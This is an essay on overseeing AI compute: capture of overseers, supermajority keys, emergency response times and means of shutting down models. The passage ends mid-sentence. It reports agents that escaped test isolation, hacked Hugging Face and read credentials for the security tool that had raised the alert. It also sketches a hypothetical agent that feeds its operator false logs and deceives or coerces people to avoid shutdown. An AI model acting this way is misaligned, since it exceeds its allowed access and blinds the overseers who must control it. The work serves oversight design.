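# Capture-resistant oversight of AI compute and speed in emergencies

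## What is compute oversight, and why restrain those who run it?

Compute means computing power, and compute oversight means monitoring or controlling the chips and data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The overseer, meaning whoever holds this power, could be a national government, an international agency, or a person or body that either appoints. Weak forms of oversight exist today. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Stronger forms, such as a switch that halts chips remotely, are still mainly proposals.

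Anyone with the power to halt a dangerous AI project can also halt a harmless one. Researchers who favour oversight have therefore proposed limits on the overseer's power, and those limits could matter a good deal when something goes wrong quickly.

### Training runs and their chips

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Most current models are neural networks, whose abilities are stored in a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program passes data through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or images. Developers do not write the abilities in by hand, so they learn what a model can do largely by testing it.

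All that repetition adds up. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations. They credit an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, with 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and assume that a real run achieves 30 per cent of this. On those figures one chip would need

$$\frac{2\times10^{25}}{0.3\times 9.9\times10^{14}} \approx 6.7\times10^{10}\ \text{seconds},$$

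which is more than 2,000 years. Ten thousand chips would finish in about eleven weeks. Developers therefore buy specialised chips, which do huge numbers of simple multiplications side by side, and wire them closely together, because the chips must exchange results throughout the run.

GPT-4 is small by later standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 25 times as many operations as training GPT-4, and that the Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Training runs have also grown longer. Epoch AI projects that runs for the most capable models will reach about nine months around 2027, and that runs longer than that won't make economic sense.

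Developers use compute for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models before the final training run that yields a named product (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). An overseer who looked only for the final run would miss most of a developer's research computing.

Compute oversight focuses on chips mostly because data, algorithms and finished models, which matter as much, are very easy to copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical, and outsiders can detect thousands of them in one place because they need a large power supply, cooling and a building that may cover several football fields. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and whoever possesses a chip can cut a user off from it. Very few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues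 note that TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only ASML builds, while Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Epoch AI traced 149 frontier models to 14 chip designs. Data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules for them could exempt phones and laptops.

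Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, noted in April that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, have since tested a method in simulations. It caught at least 96 per cent of training runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, provided the operator did not try to hide them. Some dangerous models may also need few chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute oversight could not reliably cover systems of that size.

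### What an overseer might do

The mildest power is to require reports. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Such rules depend on developers reporting honestly. Ansari finds that neither the American nor the European scheme included an independent technical check on the figures.

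An overseer who doubts a report could inspect the site, meter its power supply, or check the records that cloud companies already keep for billing. These records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. Ansari cites software that recognised training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work.

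An overseer could also have powers to restrict computing. It could refuse a developer the licence needed to buy chips or begin a training run. It could slow the chips, for example by limiting the connections between them so that they cannot form a large cluster, or it could stop them entirely. One way to stop them is an expiring licence, a permission to compute that lapses unless somebody renews it, so the overseer can halt the work by doing nothing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with this requirement built in, and warns that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace existing chips.

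### Capture

Capture means using an oversight power for something other than its purpose. People usually think of a regulator controlled by the firms it regulates, but several other parties could also capture compute oversight.

A government could use compute oversight against rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce international agreements, concedes that some arrangements would give the governments in control significant power to advance their own interests. Fear of such misuse already affects the chip trade. When the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, PC Gamer reported. Nvidia denied that it did.

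Industry could steer how the power is used. Established developers gain from licence conditions that they can meet and newcomers cannot, and they have the expertise a regulator needs to write those conditions. The literature on oversight is open to suspicion too. Several of the people who wrote the 2024 study by Sastry and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call readers' suspicion of bias healthy in their summary of the study, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

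Officials could widen the use of compute oversight, perhaps with good intentions. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) imagine the FBI using a chip-checking scheme to build a national database of who uses which chips and where. They recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so the legal question stayed open.

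Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend), might take over a mechanism for disabling chips. Nvidia, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of 1993 with a built-in route for government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Nvidia has an interest in keeping such switches out of the chips it sells, but the Clipper flaws were real.

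### The case against any overseer

Some critics would rather this power did not exist. Later writers still cite Jeremy Howard's version of this decentralist objection, from *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the full model away from almost everyone. The few who retain full access then have an enormous advantage, and people who want power will try to join them or steal from them. Howard says the board that hands out licences would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would instead regulate the risky uses of AI, make those who do harm liable for it, and leave development open.

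The physical trend in computing strengthens his worry. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely spread, with AI systems, which keep growing and moving into larger data centres. Some engineers want to reverse this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) aims to let networks of small actors train capable models without a central facility.

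Howard's conclusion depends on the premise that a model does no harm until somebody uses it, and so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The usual reply is that regulators cannot find every use. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model runs on little hardware. Thieves can also take the weights and run them where no regulator will look. Even one request for the design of a new pathogen could endanger people far from the computer that answered it. A future model that pursued unintended goals might spread through networks from inside the company that built it, before any release. On this view, some training runs may endanger everyone, and the damage could exceed anything the developer could pay for afterwards. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the world needs a way to prevent such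 runs by restricting access to compute.

Howard's premise still holds literally, because internal use is still use. But it gives a regulator little help if the first harmful use happens inside the developer's own company. The reply does depend on believing that such runs are likely enough to justify building a dangerous institution, and Sastry and colleagues argue for that largely from what future models might do. The decentralist remedy also has a drawback, because removing the overseer whose power could be captured leaves nobody able to stop a run. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a true peer-to-peer network might leave no obvious point at which anyone could intervene, a "no off-switch" problem that the decentralised AI community recognises but has not solved.

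People who accept the reply still have Howard's problem on their hands. Their answer is to create the overseer and restrain it.

### Four restraints

A narrow affordance is an oversight power limited to one or a few specified actions. For example, anyone who presses the emergency button on an escalator can stop it, but can't reverse it or identify its riders. Similarly, an overseer might be able to pause a chip but not read or alter its work. The treaty proposal mentioned above would confine enforcement to specialised AI chips, and for some agreements would let the overseer verify a claim but not restrict the user.

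A supermajority key allows an action only when a set number of independent key-holders, well above half, approve it. For example, a charity's bank might pay out only when five of its seven trustees sign. One dishonest trustee cannot release money alone, but any three can block a payment by refusing to sign. The smallest number of key-holders who can block an action is called the blocking minority.

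A disclosure limit restricts what the overseer may learn about a computation or its owner. A shop's age check works this way if it reveals only that a customer is over 18, not their date of birth. For compute, Sastry and colleagues suggest that future technology might send a regulator as little as a single bit indicating whether a computation complied with the rules. An intruder who got into the overseer's files would also find less to steal.

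A break-glass provision is an exception that lets someone bypass the normal limits in an emergency, usually with a record and a later review. For example, when an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital, a doctor who isn't normally authorized to see the patient's file can open it. The computer logs her name, and a colleague asks her the next week why she did it. This provision gives the overseer back some of the freedom that the other three restraints take away.

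### Missed stops and wrongful stops

An overseer with the power to stop training runs can make a missed stop, where it halts a run that should not continue too late or not at all. It can also make a wrongful stop, where it halts a run or system it should have left alone, either through honest error or because it has been captured.

Stopping AI computation by mistake and failing to stop it when necessary can both do harm. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, and they warn that disabling the wrong machines could in some circumstances put lives at risk. Nvidia's chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. If a necessary stop is missed, the run may produce a finished model, a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

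Most restraints on the overseer aim to prevent wrongful stops, but they could also cause missed ones. If a data centre adopted the charity's rule, five of seven key-holders would have to agree before the chips halt. No single official could shut down a competitor, but three key-holders who were asleep, bribed or unconvinced could keep a dangerous run going. Similarly, an overseer who receives only one bit of information about each computation cannot steal a company's designs, but may miss a danger that the bit was not meant to report. A break-glass provision, which lets someone bypass the usual approvals in an emergency, raises the risk of wrongful stops because that person could invent an emergency.

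The same trade-off appears in the instruments. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built comes within 0.04 of the best detection rate that theory allows for its false-alarm rate, so missing appreciably fewer runs on the same readings would mean accepting more false alarms. Collecting more readings improves detection but takes longer. When an operator used the most effective disguise the researchers tried, the detector missed up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day it missed at most 13 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent per run.

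Capture can also cause missed stops. An overseer steered by an industry may ignore a favoured company's run, and a restraint that keeps the overseer honest would then help to stop that run. A safeguard against one error often raises the risk of the other, but this case suggests that it doesn't have to.

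## How quickly would an overseer have to act?

A restraint on the overseer causes a missed stop only when it adds more delay than the situation allows. Response time, the time from the first sign of danger to confirmation that the activity has stopped, is the sum of five steps:

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{carry out}} + t_{\text{confirm}}$$

The stop succeeds if $T$ is shorter than the deadline, which is the time between that first sign and irreversible harm. Approval by several key-holders lengthens the deciding step, so an emergency response might stall there. The incidents of summer 2026 provide some real durations for checking whether it would.

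### The five steps

First, a person or a monitoring tool notices something unusual. Someone must then recognise it as dangerous, when it could equally be a software fault or one of the many odd things AI models do in testing. People with authority decide to stop the activity, and engineers carry out the order. Finally, someone confirms that everything has stopped, including any unrecorded copies.

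A disclosure limit can slow noticing, recognising and confirming. An overseer who sees little of a computation misses more signs, has less information for judging them, and can't easily check afterwards that nothing is still running. A supermajority key slows the decision. It works especially badly alongside a disclosure limit if the key-holders need persuading and the rules forbid showing them the evidence.

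Limiting an overseer to narrow powers mainly affects how long it takes to carry out an order. An overseer with a purpose-built pause button might stop a chip in seconds. But if stopping the danger requires cutting a network connection, the same overseer has to find someone else with the power to do it. A break-glass provision shortens the time needed to decide, but not the time needed to notice the danger.

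Governments and developers are poorly prepared to recognise an AI emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, studied situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection, and that developers write escalation rules and rehearse them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) gave the US government similar advice, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning,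 where people prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, which can take actions with software tools, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. Some agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. Times are in UTC.

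| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team observes some of the activity |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage | OpenAI finds a compromised software service, rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
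| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI dates its detection to 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and ends the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It does not know who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents are active inside OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | OpenAI's incident responders |
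| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has shut down | OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it could not tell the police whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop the computers they ran on, which OpenAI left running for another six days.

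On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen Hugging Face credentials that its investigators had found, but Hugging Face had already revoked them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised at that point that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

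About 281 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and when OpenAI began to stop the runs. The alert came after 276 hours. OpenAI then took 5 hours and 34 minutes, or 2 per cent of the total, to recognise the problem, decide to act and begin stopping the runs. Confirming the stop took another nine to ten days, because OpenAI was still stopping related training on 25 July and found the last version of the model only on 29 July.

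This calculation attributes nearly all the delay to noticing, but that depends on when the delay is measured from. OpenAI's staff had noticed something on 27 June. They traced the activity to the right test and saw that the agents were using a software service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The outage of early July interrupted OpenAI's cyber testing, which resumed on 7 July. OpenAI began the lasting stop only on 19 July, 22 days after the 27 June alert. When the service failed on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. So nobody with authority recognised the danger, even though some people at OpenAI had the facts. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

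The five and a half hours on 19 July were harmful too. Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised it. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with later alerts, which would lengthen the noticing step again.

Outsiders have checked only part of this chronology. OpenAI hired two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June and the response from 19 July onwards fall outside those dates, so their timing is known only from OpenAI's account.

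OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. If the staff on call can't establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June, who were uncertain, would have had to stop the test if the monitors had classed the activity as severe enough to page them. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

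### Other incidents of the summer

In the Medicare portal incident, the access took place on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from being slow to report it. Either way, a government overseer can't begin to respond until somebody tells it about the incident.

Outsiders often discovered these incidents. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says that Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, and that independent researchers uncovered the agents' activity on RubyGems, a large repository of shared code. OpenAI later confirmed both cases, though it called the RubyGems activity benign. An overseer who monitored only chips and electricity would probably have missed both, because the computers were doing the kind of work their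 owner bought them for.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had announced that it would also pause other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that let those models operate tools. OpenAI itself decided on the wider pause, within five days of the incident.

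### Three different deadlines

Five days might be ample or hopeless, depending on what the model is doing.

Some training runs will become dangerous only weeks later. The Hugging Face incident began this way. In May, agents in OpenAI training runs started leaving each other messages, and OpenAI says that the research agents behind July's message board were trained while the earlier board existed. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so even a committee that met monthly could have considered it in time. An overseer with that much time can also use slow instruments, such as Kimpson and colleagues' detector, which needed a full day of electricity readings to catch most disguised runs. But nobody knew on 26 May that the deadline was 46 days away, and without agreed warning signs an overseer can't tell whether it has weeks or hours to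 act.

An overseer has much less time once a model is already acting on outside systems. In July, the agents first stole data from Hugging Face's servers 76 hours after they returned to the internet and 19 hours after they found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Less than two days after that theft, they were downloading the company's private source code. An overseer would therefore have had about three days at best to prevent the first theft, and less than one if the first warning had come when the agents found the credentials.

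Those figures come from one incident with unusually weak defences. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the security of the test environment "extremely lax" in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, describes the hack as negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. If they are right, stronger isolation would have given an overseer more time than any change to the approval rules. But an overseer has to plan for careless developers too, and later models may need fewer hours.

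Once copies of a model have left the data centre, stopping the original run no longer ends the danger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Gulf News a system that obtains computing power from an outside cloud company. The developer can't switch it off there, and whoever is paying for the hardware may not know that it is running. Overseers would then have to search for the copies and find them faster than new ones are made.

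### Means of shutting down a model

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explore how governments could halt dangerous AI development altogether. An appendix gives their initial list of emergency measures. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a rogue system that runs only in data centres, though authorities must first find the hardware, for example by tracing the system's internet address. They rate chip shut-off switches and other data-centre controls as technically ready. They give enforcement mechanisms built into the chips themselves their lowest rating, which they reserve for technologies without a working prototype. They call these ratings preliminary.

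Barnett and colleagues are much less hopeful about stopping a system that has spread to personal computers, because finding every copy could be "effectively impossible". Authorities could slow the spread by making cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work sites check that their customers are real people. They could also fit power grids, stock markets and supply chains with circuit breakers, which would limit the damage but not stop the AI. As last resorts, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and releasing cyber weapons that spread to the affected machines. They don't know whether any of this would work.

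RAND researchers arrived at similarly drastic options for an AI that has spread across the world. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a second-hand account, lists using one AI to destroy another, shutting down the internet, and setting off a nuclear EMP. Michael Vermeer, a senior researcher at RAND, says there that we are unprepared for such a case. Gruetzemacher (2026) also sees a lack of preparation in research, arguing that it has concentrated on prevention and paid very little attention to what people should do once a system is outside human control. His framework covers containing and neutralising the system, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it.

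None of these measures shortens the earlier steps. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. OpenAI already had that ability for the test on 27 June and chose not to use it. It was slower at finding everything related to the model, and it is now building tools that let responders identify and halt tests across the company.

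### Cutting the power

People often propose to stop a rogue AI by pulling the plug. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper of October 2026, examined whether American authorities could do it. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough. They place the measure at the end of a ladder of six responses, each with its own way of failing:

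1. The developer, or the firm that deploys the system, detects and monitors what it is doing. The AI may hide its activity, or nobody may be watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from the network and revokes its credentials. It may hold credentials that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on other people's machines.
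4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building. The operator may refuse, be out of reach or have lost control of its systems, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities force internet carriers and others to cut the building's connections. They must reach many private companies, and one missed connection defeats the effort.
6. A utility, the grid operator or the government cuts the grid supply. Backup power may keep the building running, or the AI may use computers abroad.

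Officials would turn to the grid only after earlier responses had failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might have turned its own monitoring and credentials against the people in charge, or the people responsible might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deliberately cause all of these failures, for example by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

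They illustrate this with a moderately dangerous system, because in a civilisation-threatening emergency officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented data-centre space. The model's original developer has no control over the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creating new credentials as it goes. It extorts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Weeks pass before anyone has to decide what to do.

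Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Backup power is the best documented. They cite two recent events where data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. In one such case, data centres ran on backup power for several days after a fire at a Virginia substation in summer 2025, according to Gottlieb's newsletter *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environmental agency.

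Federal emergency orders depend on data centres being able to keep computing on their own generators. In January 2026, the US energy secretary authorised PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to tell data centres to switch to their generators during a cold snap to free electricity for households (Bloomberg, *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households*, 2026). From May to July, the Energy Department issued six more such emergency authorisations to PJM and another operator, though the operators said they had not yet needed to use them (Spotlight PA, 2026).

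Some new data centres will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, which analyses infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects that rely mainly on power generated on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, the centre switched to diesel generators. To cut the power at such a centre, an overseer would need people on site to stop both the turbines and the generators.

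According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, the Energy Department can temporarily require almost any change to how the electricity system operates in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues still consider the grid a weak backstop. They think that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

Colgan and colleagues' paper is about models in use. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. A large training run would be easier to locate, but generators and legal doubts would obstruct a power cut there too. The paper also excludes systems that can move to new computers faster than anyone can detect them and issue an order, because cutting their power is unlikely to work.

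### Is approval the slowest step?

In July 2026, OpenAI's decision to stop took at most five and a half hours, far less than noticing the problem, which took more than eleven days, or tracking down the rest, which took more than nine. The decision on 27 June was wrong, and a faster procedure would only have produced it sooner. A second opinion might have helped if the person giving it had understood what the message board meant.

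But OpenAI was stopping its own test on its own computers, so it needed nobody's permission. A government facing a reluctant company might wait much longer for approval to act than for an alert. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play a US National Security Council committee that must recommend a response to an acute AI crisis. A real committee would first have to assemble and be briefed. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests agreeing in advance on crisis protocols that international organisations could activate without waiting for governments to reach a consensus.

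Approval delays also matter more as detection improves. If several key-holders had needed twelve hours to agree in July, the time from the agents' return to the internet to the first stop would have grown from 281 hours to 293, or about 4 per cent. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause suspicious activity about an hour after the monitors flag it, so a twelve-hour approval would lengthen the response from about one hour to about thirteen. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, even the thirteen-hour response would have come in time, provided the key-holders had approved the stop.

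## How much time do supermajority keys cost, and what do they buy?

Approval by several key-holders can take forty minutes, or it can take more than a week, and the number of keys accounts for little of the difference. The main reason to accept any delay from a supermajority key is to keep a captured minority from using the overseer's power.

### How k-of-n approval works

Under a supermajority key, or k-of-n rule, any k of the n key-holders can authorise an action. The charity with seven trustees has n = 7 and k = 5, so its blocking minority is n − k + 1 = 3.

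An order to halt a group of chips might go through these steps:

1. Someone writes the exact command, naming the chips, the action and how long it lasts.
2. That person sends the command to the key-holders, with the evidence for it.
3. Each holder checks that the command does what its description claims, and decides whether the evidence justifies it.
4. The holders who agree sign the command with their keys.
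5. The chips check that k valid signatures have arrived for that exact command, then carry it out.

The last step takes a computer a fraction of a second. People do the rest, and nearly all the delay comes from them.

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. In the simplest arrangement, a multisignature, each chip stores all n public keys and counts the valid signatures.

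A threshold signature does the counting in the mathematics instead. The chip stores one public key, and each holder has only a share of the matching private key. Adi Shamir described a way to split a secret like this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). To split a secret number s, pick random numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and form the curve

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}.$$

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any k of these points determine the curve, and therefore s, which is f(0). With only k − 1 points, every value of s remains possible. If k is 2, for example, the curve is a straight line, which two points fix and one does not. (Real systems do this in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.)

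In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses their share of the key to compute a partial signature on the command. Any k partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. The shares themselves never have to be combined, so signing doesn't expose the whole key to any one machine.

The scheme guarantees only that k shares were used. A chip can't check whether the holders read the evidence or whether their shares were stolen.

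### Multiparty control of training runs

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs before they start. Modified AI chips would begin a large computation only when every party had signed it. The parties could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

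Since every party must sign, k equals n and a single refusal blocks the run. That might be tolerable for a start switch, because if a key-holder is asleep, the run begins late, which costs the developer money but endangers nobody. But the signatures don't protect against a danger that appears in the sixth week of an approved run. To halt the run at that point, the overseer needs a separate stop command or approvals that expire during the run. A stop might reasonably require fewer keys than a start.

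Similar ideas have appeared before and since. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two AI institutes that, worried about each other's risk-taking, trade some control over their systems. In the simplest version, a program runs only after several users have entered passwords. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could block certain kinds of training unless one or more authorities had signed that specific run. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider having the chips encrypt the model's weights at the end of training, so that several parties might have to help decrypt them before release. They warn that the laboratory could still misuse the model internally.

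None of this technology is ready to use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the main technical approaches, such as splitting a model between parties or computing on encrypted data, as still needing research. In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control, and listed how to manage keys, who should sign and how much delay signing adds among the open questions. Another open question is what the chips should do when a signatory doesn't answer, which might matter most in an emergency.

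Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent. These locks keep a nuclear weapon from working until several authorised people unlock it, which shows that engineers can tie a very destructive machine to an approval procedure. They are a poorer guide to shared judgement, because in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the officers who carry it out confirm that the order is genuine without voting on whether it is wise. Also, a nuclear weapon doesn't go off while it stays locked, but a dangerous training run continues while the stop command waits for signatures.

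Sastry and colleagues also warn about vetoes. Shared control spreads power by preventing anyone from starting a risky run alone, but it also lets any party hold up a technology that all the others want. They note that well-meant veto rights in other fields have blocked desirable projects, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

### Seven key-holders

Some arithmetic shows what each extra key costs and buys. Suppose seven people hold keys to a stop command. The overseer can reach each of them within an hour with probability 0.8. Each is captured, and so willing to misuse the power, with probability 0.1. All these chances are independent. If each of n people has some property with probability p, the chance that at least k of them have it is

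$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Setting p to 0.8 gives the chance of reaching enough holders within the hour, and 0.1 gives the chance that captured holders are numerous enough to act or to block action.

| Keys needed | Enough holders reachable within an hour | Captured holders can act | Captured holders can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 52% | 0.00001% |
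| 2 | 99.96% | 15% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring four keys instead of one is worthwhile because it makes abuse about 190 times less likely and lowers the response rate by only about three percentage points. Requiring a fifth key lowers the response rate much more. The overseer would fail to reach enough holders in about one emergency in seven, up from one in thirty. It would also be harder for captured holders to halt a rival's harmless run, but about ten times easier for them to protect a favoured company's dangerous one.

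The first column assumes that every holder who can be reached will agree to a necessary stop. If each instead has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the four-key figure falls to 89.8 per cent and the five-key figure to 69.2 per cent.

A stop that misses the one-hour deadline may still come soon after. If holders who didn't answer in the first hour have the same chance of answering in the second, five keys can be gathered within two hours 99.8 per cent of the time, again counting only whether holders can be reached. Requiring a fifth key therefore greatly reduces the chance of stopping in time when the deadline is an hour away, but has little effect when it is a day away.

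The protection from capture depends heavily on the assumption that holders are captured independently. Suppose one government appoints four of the seven holders, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will use all four for its own ends. Under a four-key rule it needs nobody else, so the chance of abuse rises from 0.27 per cent to about 10 per cent. Under a five-key rule it also needs one captured holder among the other three, so the chance is 2.7 per cent. Restoring roughly the original protection would take six keys, but the overseer can reach six holders within the hour only 57.7 per cent of the time. Preventing any one body from appointing four holders would cause far less delay.

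Absences can also coincide. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an event such as a regional network failure makes four holders unreachable at once, the chance of a four-key response drops from 96.7 to 87 per cent.

### Choosing the number of keys

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the general trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the group would later decide. She faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on her. These fall as more people have to agree, and disappear under unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort spent on reaching agreement. They grow with the number of people required, and grow steeply near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand something in return for consent.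 She would choose the k that minimises

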